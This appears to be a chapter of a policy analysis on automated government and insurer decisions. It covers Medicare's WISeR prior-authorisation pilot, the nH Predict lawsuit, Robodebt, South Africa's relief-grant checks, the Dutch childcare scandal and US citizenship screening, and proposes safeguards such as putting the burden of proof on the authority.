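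*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) describes Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old patient in Washington. He had been getting steroid injections since 2014 for pain that ran from his lower back to his big toe, and each one usually worked for about two years. The pain returned, and in early February his doctor asked the state's contractor, Virtix Health, to approve another injection. Virtix refused, but approved it after his doctor resubmitted the request, and he had the injection in late April. By then he had gone from one cane to two and then to a walker, and was struggling to look after his wife.

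### One request, step by step

The public account of Badalamente's case does not include his medical file or the reason for the refusal. But every request goes through the same steps, and a fact about the patient can get lost at several of them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes most of these steps in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

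1. **Submission.** The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and treatment, along with records such as visit notes, test results and earlier treatments. If it leaves out the note saying that the last injection worked for two years, the reviewers will not know.
2. **Software review.** The contractor uses software to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible. Software may miss a fact that appears only in a doctor's free-text notes.
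3. **Clinician review.** A clinician with relevant expertise must review every request before the contractor refuses it. She works from the file and does not examine the patient.
4. **Decision.** The contractor should answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. If a refusal does not explain what was missing, the doctor's office has to guess.
5. **Resubmission.** The doctor can resubmit as often as he likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician who works for the contractor. This is the best chance to add a missing fact, but it takes time.
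6. **Appeal.** Medicare's formal appeals are against unpaid claims, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment.

Patients can appeal only after having the treatment, so they risk having to pay for it. Badalamente could not have formally appealed while he was waiting for his injection, although press reports often call a resubmission an appeal.

A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and bill Medicare, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The same contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

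### The government's case

Medicare has good reasons to check some of these treatments. They cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, according to calculations by KFF, a health policy research group, reported in Financial Express. Average spending each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients, for example by causing bleeding or infection.

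Waste is also a wider problem. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of all payments, though this figure includes payments with inadequate paperwork as well as fraud.

The financial argument for review is much stronger for skin substitutes than for Badalamente's injection. All the other treatments on the list together cost about $2 billion. CMS reviews skin substitutes only in states with a regional coverage rule for them, and it has separately changed how it pays for them.

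CMS also points to several safeguards. Software cannot refuse a request on its own. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often it refuses. It must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission and earns nothing from a refusal that is later reversed. CMS audits decisions and can cut a contractor's pay or remove it from the programme. WISeR excludes emergency care and does not change what Medicare covers.

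Use of these treatments fell after the programme began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study of the first six months by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the six states relative to the rest of the country, and the other listed treatments fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in the use of treatments that did not need approval, so WISeR probably caused the fall.

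Neprash said the study could not show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients may have lost care because their doctors stopped making requests. Counts of refusals would miss these patients, and, as with other selective labels, the data would not show how they would have done with treatment.

### What a contractor earns by refusing

Under WISeR, contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a treatment. The American Hospital Association put the share at 10% to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives a maximum of 25%. This newsletter, which campaigns against WISeR, also reports that CMS's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The digital rights group EFF sued CMS and obtained records that include the actuary's estimates.

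CMS replies that its quality scores discourage wrongful refusals. But EFF (2026) found in the released records that low scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5% to 10%.

Whether a cut of that size would deter wrongful refusals depends on how many of them stand, as an invented example shows. Suppose Medicare pays $1,000 for a treatment and the contractor's share is 15%, so it earns $150 from every refusal that stands. It earns $150,000 from 1,000 justified refusals. It also wrongly refuses 100 people, of whom 60 get approval on resubmission, and earns $6,000 from the other 40. A 10% cut would cost it $15,600, leaving it worse off than if it had made no wrongful refusals. But if 200 wrongful refusals stood, the contractor would keep $162,000 after the cut, $12,000 more than it would have earned from the justified refusals alone. The threat of losing the contract may therefore be a stronger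 deterrent, if CMS's audits find the mistakes.

The contractor loses its payment only if someone gets the refusal reversed. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old patient in Seattle, paid for his own back injection after repeated refusals, according to Fu. If nobody successfully claimed the money back from Medicare, refusing him could still have counted as a saving, even if he needed the injection.

CMS had another way to pay for reviews. GAO notes that the regional contractors who review other Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they get no share of the savings from a refusal.

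In May 2026, GAO decided that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO did not assess whether contractors' decisions were correct.

Congress has not stopped the programme. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that the Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but a temporary spending law that runs until 11 December 2026 left the programme in place.

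### The first months

CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and other problems. The table combines Hanson's account of the CMS letters with what EFF and the press found about refusals.

| State | Contractor | Early results and problems |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved; sent some blank or incomplete decision letters |
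| Texas | Cohere Health | Approved an estimated 62% of requests at the first attempt |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Planned to approve every request until its software was ready; missed an extended deadline of 5 February to open its portal |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it on 27 February |

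The Texas estimate came from federal and company officials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The total number of refusals is less clear. EFF wrote that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, but Financial Express, citing EFF, gives 5,944 for two contractors over the same period.

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* says that EFF, in its lawsuit, compares WISeR's approval rate in Texas with a rate of about 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Medicare patients choose. The comparison is weak because WISeR covers only treatments that the government suspects are overused. A high refusal rate could mean that the contractor is too strict, many requests are unjustified, or doctors are sending incomplete files.

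The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. In June, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its slow decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

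The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Virtix told Fu that it made decisions within a few days and that some delays happened because doctors left out documents or were slow to challenge refusals.

### What caused the harm

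Some of the harm came from administrative delays. In March, medical staff in Ohio told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited for answers, and one staff member reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. Before the launch, Innovaccer had said it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and in April some features were still unfinished. If Innovaccer was still approving everything in March, those patients were suffering because of slow paperwork, not a model's errors.

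Bill Curry's problem was also administrative. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent 10 hours on the road over two trips to get one injection. His clinic then wanted him to make a third trip to fill in a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

The harm caused by the payment terms is harder to measure. They give contractors a motive to refuse, but that does not explain why Virtix refused a particular patient. An auditor could look for evidence by comparing how often contractors refuse cheap and expensive treatments when patients' files are similarly strong, or by paying some contractors a flat fee and comparing their decisions with those of the others.

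The software's role is the least clear. Cohere says it never uses its technology to refuse care, only to automate approvals. If so, clinicians made all the refusals in Texas. But software that approves the easy requests also determines which ones clinicians read, and clinicians who see only the rest may come to expect to refuse requests. EFF asked CMS for tests of the systems' accuracy and bias, and says important questions about them remain. For each refusal, an auditor would need the software's output, the clinician's reasons and the full file to separate the software's mistakes from the clinician's.

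The coverage rule could also be the problem. Medicare used to review only a small percentage of claims before paying, so a rule that fitted some patients badly may have done little harm. WISeR could enforce the same rule consistently and make many more decisions that don't suit the patient, even if its software works correctly.

Any of these explanations could apply to Badalamente, or to Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran whose back pain had left him unable to walk. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Edgerly waited three weeks for a refusal and four more for approval. The later approvals suggest that both men qualified for treatment, but their doctors may have added documents that the first requests lacked.

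A count of refusals cannot show how many were inappropriate, although the newsletter cites the records as evidence of thousands of inappropriate refusals. Hanson also notes that CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Private Medicare Advantage plans have used prior authorisation for much longer. A Senate investigation from October 2024, summarised by the think tank CEPR, found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS refused a disproportionate share of requests for care after a hospital stay. According to notes from a CVS meeting in March 2022, cutting back on prior authorisation would cause losses "too large to move forward".

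UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with earlier patients. Suppose half of the patients like her recover within 20 days and half need longer. An estimate of 20 days might be useful for planning, but if the insurer stopped paying on day 20, half of those patients would lose care they still needed.

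In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the estimates to end payment against the advice of patients' doctors, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says they paid for about a year of care after UnitedHealth stopped paying.

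UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company says that the tool helps its staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Both accounts could be partly true if employees made the final decisions but usually followed the estimate. Internal records could help settle this by showing how often payment ended on the predicted day even though the patient's notes supported a longer stay.

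In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In spring 2026 the case was still in discovery, and no court had decided whether the central allegations were true. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* reports that UnitedHealth had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool.

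The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. Very few patients appealed, so their success rate does not establish the error rate for all patients.

### What appeal figures can show

According to KFF, Medicare Advantage plans together refused about 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests to approve care in 2024, or just under 8%. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans reversed about 81% of those they reconsidered.

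| What happened | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

If every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate for all refusals is between about 9%, if none of the 885 refusals that were not appealed was wrong, and about 98%, if all of them were. The 81% overturn rate cannot be used to locate the true rate within that range, because the appealed refusals are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the other refusals may be wrong less often. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can.

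A refusal can be reversed even when the reviewer made no mistake. A health plan might refuse a scan because the file contains no examination notes and approve it when the notes arrive. The patient should get the scan. A clearer request form might have prevented the refusal, but a stricter reviewer would not have.

For a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general had experts review a random sample of 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, though the sample was small and is now old.

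Formal appeal figures will be even less useful for WISeR, because patients who never get the treatment cannot appeal. CMS could learn more by reviewing a random sample of first refusals and following the patients whose doctors did not resubmit.

### Rules about individual patients

Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, and on Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS guidance from February 2024 applies this rule to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but the decision must be based on the patient's circumstances rather than on a larger set of data. A plan cannot end post-hospital care solely because of a predicted length of stay.

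The rule is close to the "right to be an exception" that Cen and Raghavan propose, since an insurer must consider evidence that the general pattern does not fit a patient. It does not specify how much weight a doctor's recommendation should have. Patil and Hoadley, writing for Georgetown University, note that CMS has also clarified that Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same benefits as traditional Medicare.

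Federal rules also require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's refusal of care as medically unnecessary. Some states have similar laws for other insurance. California's, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse care on these grounds. It also requires any software used in the review to take the individual patient into account and not rely solely on data about groups. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that push insurers to show that AI supports human judgement rather than replaces it. Artificer Health reports that the WISeR states of Washington, Texas and Arizona bar insurers from using AI alone to refuse care.

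These state laws generally do not protect Medicare patients, because they do not govern traditional Medicare and federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal law also largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance law. A 60-year-old in Texas with state-regulated insurance may therefore have a state-law protection that her 70-year-old neighbour on Medicare lacks. Under WISeR, the neighbour depends on CMS's own requirement that a clinician review every refusal.

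### What the safeguards would have caught

That requirement applied from WISeR's first day, so a clinician should have reviewed Badalamente's request before Virtix refused it. If the file showed that earlier injections had worked and the coverage criteria allowed another, the clinician should have noticed. If his doctor's office had left out that history, the clinician could have learned of it only by asking. A rule that only clinicians may refuse requests does not require them to contact anyone, and it cannot help a patient whose decision letter is delayed by a backlog.

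The federal rule on individual circumstances would be more useful against what the families allege in the nH Predict case. UnitedHealth would break the rule today if it stopped paying because the predicted day had arrived, despite notes that justified more care. The rule came too late for Lokken, who died in 2023. To enforce the rule, an investigator would still have to show that the prediction was the reason payment ended, which is difficult if an employee also recorded a clinical reason.

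Taking back a contractor's payment after a successful appeal would have done little for the WISeR patients described here. Curry's request did not end in a refusal, and Badalamente and Edgerly were first refused but got approval before treatment. Their contractor should earn nothing from those refusals, but losing its fee would not make up for the weeks they spent in pain.

CMS's monitoring caught the backlogs, some within weeks, but was much less effective at ending them. Virtix was still missing deadlines months later.

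CMS is also exempting doctors with good records from review. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) explains that a doctor needs an approval rate of at least 90% on ten or more requests to qualify. The exemptions were due to start in Washington on 6 July. A doctor whose ten requests each had a 62% chance of approval, the early rate in Texas, would have about a 6% chance of qualifying. Doctors who treat unusual patients may find it hardest to qualify, even though a general rule is most likely to misjudge those patients.

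A better remedy for delay would be to approve any request the contractor has not answered within three days. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything until its software was ready suggests that automatic approval is practical. Medicare would pay for some unnecessary treatments, so CMS might exclude the most expensive or dangerous treatments from this rule. But contractors earn nothing from an approval, so they would have a strong reason to answer on time.

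## Deciding benefits and immigration status

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government told many Australians who had received welfare payments that they owed money, and they had to prove that they did not. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Officials took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

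Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her annual income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$100, so the woman seems to have received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The table compares her with two other people who also earned A$26,000 that year, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income.

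| When she earned the A$26,000 | True overpayment | Overpayment according to averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before claiming | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Evenly through the year | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| While claiming | A$6,500 | A$5,200 |

The tax record is accurate in all three cases. Averaging gives the right answer for the steady earner, but it produces a false debt for the first woman and misses A$1,300 owed by the woman in the third case. It is therefore a poor way to catch cheats, and it can harm honest people.

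Robodebt was a fixed rule with no machine learning, but it failed in a way that a learned model also can, by applying a general assumption to people whose circumstances were different. According to an Austaxpolicy article, whose author also wrote an expert report on averaging, the assumption of stable earnings fits badly for people without standard full-time hours. It is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A model trained on yearly totals could not have told the three women apart either, because its inputs would not include the dates of the earnings.

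Officials asked the recipient to explain a mismatch when they could have looked for the fortnightly figures themselves. If she did not send enough information, they recorded a debt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job she left five years earlier. The government collected the debts from later welfare payments, tax refunds and bank accounts.

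### The findings and the compensation

Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims averaged roughly A$4,100 per person.

A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required them to consider actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal prepared for Cabinet a few weeks later said that the law would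 not have to change, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the entry for *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A settlement the following year added about A$112 million.

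The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. Beach, who called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration", approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026, including A$475 million for compensation. Because of the settlement, no trial will test the new allegation.

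About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After A$35 million goes to the company that helped fund the case, compensation averages about A$3,500 each. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

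### South Africa's relief grant

Robodebt mostly took back money that people had already received, whereas South Africa's automated checks stop people from getting a benefit in the first place. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, or about US$23, to people whose income is R624 or less.

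The social security agency, SASSA, checks each applicant's details against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks banks how much money entered the applicant's account that month. A woman whose brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother can fail the bank check, even though the money isn't for her.

The rule also wrongly passes some people. A provision in LawLibrary's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022) tests each bank account separately. Someone who receives R600 in each of three accounts therefore passes with R1,800, while the woman who receives R700 in her one account fails.

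From April 2022, the bank result prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. Mail & Guardian reported that an amendment that August removed the bank check as the final test. But in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a challenge to the grant rules, High Court judge Twala (2025) still described the bank check as taking precedence.

Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred any evidence they had not provided with the original application. The woman with R700 could not send a pharmacy receipt on appeal because the application form had given her no way to upload one.

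In January 2025 Twala ruled that the database and bank checks were unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He also ruled that:

- people must be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online
- income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, so a one-off gift does not count
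- applicants may submit new evidence on appeal
- the government must produce plans to pay approved applicants on time and to raise the grant and the income limit.

He accepted that a scheme of this size needs protection against abuse and allowed the agency to keep asking applicants how they support themselves. But he concluded that the government was using the checks to keep down the number of recipients and save money. It had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million.

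The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's argument that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury's lawyer said the wider changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. He conceded that no system is perfect and said some compromises were necessary. Judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office.

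The court reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development has since told Parliament that it cannot finalise a permanent income support policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

### How many people the checks excluded

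The number of people benefiting from the grant fell by about 5.3 million when the rules changed. According to the judgment, the agency had approved 10.9 million people in March 2022, just before the change. Gaffley, a legal scholar, describes a larger fall, from 16 million people at the start of the grant to 5.6 million by 2022, and attributes it to the new digital application process. Both of his figures appear in the judgment, but about half of that fall happened before the rules changed.

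The number of applications fell as well. The July figures below come from GroundUp (2022) and the others from the judgment.

| | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| By July 2022 | 11.3 million | 5.2 million | 46% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The approval rate did not change between March and April, so the fall in April came from the halving of applications. April had so few applications because everyone already receiving the grant had to apply again, and applications opened only in the last week or so of the month (Damons, 2022, *Seven million people have applied for the R350 grant since Saturday*).

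By July more people had applied, but a smaller share qualified. At the March approval rate, about 7.8 million of the 11.3 million applicants would have got the grant. By this calculation, the drop in applications since March accounts for about 3.1 million of the fall in recipients, and the lower approval rate for about 2.6 million.

The checks alone do not explain the 2.6 million. The income limit had dropped from R595 to R350 at the same time, and the minister gave this as the reason for the low numbers. Some applications were also still waiting for a decision. The Institute for Economic Justice, which later brought the court case, blamed the income limit, the bank check and the online-only process, according to GroundUp's *R350-a-month grant extended until March 2024*. Approvals recovered after August 2022, when the government raised the limit to R624, but the bank rule changed in the same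 month, so the recovery does not show how much each change contributed.

Better evidence about the checks comes from a survey of 900 people who lived in poverty and had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Development Pathways reports that more than 70% of unsuccessful applications had failed the means test, and that on average 76% of those refusals were wrong. The survey included only poor people who had missed out, so the error rate for all refusals is probably lower. In court, the applicants quoted a 2021 estimate, from before the stricter rules, that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%.

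Other people were never checked because they did not apply. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), a quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant had not applied, although on average 70% of these non-applicants were eligible. Some did not think they qualified (23.3%), did not know how to apply (17.5%) or had no device to apply on (14.6%). The form was available only in English.

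*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer told the court that there are a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The tribunal consults the same kinds of record that led to the refusal, so it would probably repeat any mistake. The appeal figures are therefore much weaker evidence that most refusals were right than they normally would be, and they are of little use for estimating the error rate.

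### The Dutch childcare benefit case

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and used a risk model that learned from past cases to help select applications for officials to check. When officials found small faults, the rules for recovering money could leave families with large debts. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected them.

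A risk score of this kind is weak evidence against any one family, because when fraud is rare, most of the people a model flags may be innocent. But if a check had ended with a correct decision, most families would have suffered only some worry and lost time. The way the authority recovered money did more damage.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €13,000 a year. The benefit covers €12,000, and the parents must pay the other €1,000 but can prove payment of only €900. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by the unproven share of the total cost, or about €92. In such cases, the tax authority instead reclaimed the whole €12,000. It also refused affordable payment plans to many parents whom it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

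The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so judges could find that officials had applied the rule correctly and uphold a decision that ruined a family. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the selected families would have faced the same demands. A proportionate recovery rule would have protected them even if the selection was biased. An agency that wants to limit the harm from a faulty model should therefore look first at what happens to people after the model flags them.

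### Checking citizenship

Databases can also be wrong about who is a citizen. The US Department of Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which agencies once used mainly to check whether immigrants could receive federal benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it to look for non-citizens on state voter rolls, according to PolitiFact. Immigrants who have become citizens are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged, because an old record may still list them as non-citizens.

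In December 2025 a Justice Department official said that the government had checked 47.5 million voter records and found several thousand non-citizens. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that when the two agencies involved were asked whether these were confirmed or only possible cases, one declined to comment and the other did not answer the question. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in every 10,000 records, it would produce 4,750 false flags, enough to account for the several thousand reported.

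The government's published accuracy figure measures how often staff verified records correctly during manual reviews. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that the department lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The figure does not measure the share of flagged voters who are citizens, and no national figure for that seems to have been published.

According to The Texas Tribune, reporters found that the system had wrongly flagged at least 87 voters in 29 Texas counties as noncitizens. All three people it flagged in Duval County were citizens, as were more than half of those it flagged in Boone County, Missouri. These places may not be typical, since officials who found mistakes had more reason to talk to reporters.

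Texas told counties to demand proof of citizenship and to remove people who did not reply from the voter rolls. According to The Texas Tribune, a spokesperson for the secretary of state said that counties had confirmed the citizenship of a handful of voters, "which means the process is working exactly as it should", and that people had 30 days to respond. The process works for a citizen who opens the letter and can find her papers, but it may fail one who has moved. Suppose a county writes to 100 people, of whom 30 prove that they are citizens, 10 turn out not to be and 60 never reply. Between 30% and 90% of the flags were wrong, depending on how many of the 60 are citizens. If the county removes everyone who did not reply, its records will show 70 cancelled registrations, which could be mistaken for 70 confirmed non-citizens.

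In April 2026, the state's secretary of state wrote to the federal agency that runs SAVE to raise concerns about the system's accuracy, according to The Texas Tribune.

### Face recognition and asylum software

US immigration officers also use an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with government records. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that they treated an apparent match as definitive. He said an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. There appears to be no published error rate for the app's use on the street. Even a very accurate app would be dangerous under such a rule, because officers could ignore any evidence offered by a person it misidentified.

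In a 2025 evaluation, Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews. The tool saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case, but 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial.

That figure concerns summaries, not asylum decisions, and it would not count a summary that was accurate but left out the sentence a claim depended on. For example, an applicant may mention only once, late in a long interview, that the police came to her parents' house after she fled. A caseworker who reads the summary first should still read the transcript before refusing her, even though this reduces the time saved. The applicant or her lawyer could also check the summary for omissions.

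Another Home Office tool recommends which migrants' cases officials should pursue. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International indicate that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason. The Home Office has said that the tool follows fixed rules and that a person reviews every recommendation. But the extra writing gives a busy official a reason to agree, as it did for the benefits reviewer described earlier. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that incentive.

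### Making the authority prove its claim

These cases differ in law and technology, but four safeguards would have helped in most of them. One is to require the authority to prove that a person owes money or has lost a right. Officials could still use a match or mismatch to decide whom to investigate, but they would need the fortnightly earnings, the purpose of the deposit or the current citizenship record before demanding money or withdrawing a right.

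Governments automated these checks partly to avoid that work. If an official had spent ten hours on each Robodebt case, at A$100 an hour, checking all 433,000 people would have cost A$433 million. At one hour per case, it would have cost about A$43 million. Both figures are less than the roughly A$660 million that the two settlements may cost, and the checks would have identified people who really owed money.

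The rule needs an exception when only the claimant has the evidence, for example about a job that paid in cash. An agency can reasonably ask her for it and draw conclusions if she refuses without a good reason. Silence alone is weaker evidence, because the agency's letter may never have reached her. An agency can also fairly expect a new applicant to show that she qualifies. But once she has explained her circumstances, an agency that wants to count her brother's R700 as income should have to show that it was income.

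### Keeping payments and status in place during a review

Proof that a decision was wrong comes too late if a family has already lost its income or a migrant has already been deported. Authorities should therefore keep payments, voter registration and immigration status in place until someone has reviewed the case.

Continuing to pay people during a review costs money when the authority turns out to be right. Suppose South Africa's agency wants to stop 900 people's monthly grants of R370, 300 of them wrongly, and a review takes a month. Paying everyone for that month costs R333,000, of which R222,000 goes to people who do not qualify. The delay is worthwhile if R370 matters at least twice as much to someone with no other income as it does to the Treasury. Most people would probably accept that it does, given that the grant is worth less than half the price of a basic diet.

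The government objects that the grant is awarded month by month and so needs rapid checks. A time limit on the review would answer much of this objection. Payments to ineligible people are a real problem, and GroundUp's *SASSA recovers R150-million in ineligible grants payments* shows that the agency tries to recover the money. If the agency has specific evidence that a criminal is collecting grants under stolen names, it should be able to stop those payments at once and review the case within days.

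The case for waiting is stronger in immigration, because a repayment cannot undo a deportation. Voter rolls need a different compromise. An official could leave a flagged person registered but ask for proof of citizenship when she comes to vote, or let her cast a ballot that counts only if her citizenship is confirmed. Either method guards against illegal votes without removing a citizen from the roll because she missed a letter.

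### A route for people who are offline

As the applicants' lawyer pointed out, the court's order lets new applicants who cannot use the online system apply at an office, and everybody else can carry on as before. Staff would therefore not have to deal with 15 million people a month, which South Africa's lawyers argued they could never do.

Suppose 2% of the 15 million need help once a year and each visit takes 20 minutes. Those 300,000 visits would take 100,000 hours, or the work of about 67 full-time staff. If the same people had to come every month, the agency would need about 800 staff, so it should not make people repeat the visit unless something has changed. The government says it has installed self-service kiosks, but according to Roberts, the applicants' lawyer replied that only some offices have them. A kiosk would also be little help to someone who cannot read the English form.

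Letting people claim in person at an office need not weaken fraud control, because staff can compare a person's face with her identity document. More claims would succeed, and a government might be unable to afford them. If so, it should lower the income limit openly, because relying on a difficult form to keep numbers down tends to exclude people without phones, who are often the poorest.

### Correcting everyone affected

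Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt. Each time a tribunal rejected averaging, the person who appealed won, but the department kept using the method against others. An authority should have to search for similar cases as soon as a tribunal or its own staff find an error that the system could have repeated. It should suspend the faulty rule until the search is finished.

Computers make such a search fairly quick. Australia could find everyone whose debt came from averaging because its records showed how officials had calculated each debt. Texas could recheck every naturalised citizen on its lists, including those who did not answer the letter. Agencies can do this only if they record the reason for each decision and keep the data they used.

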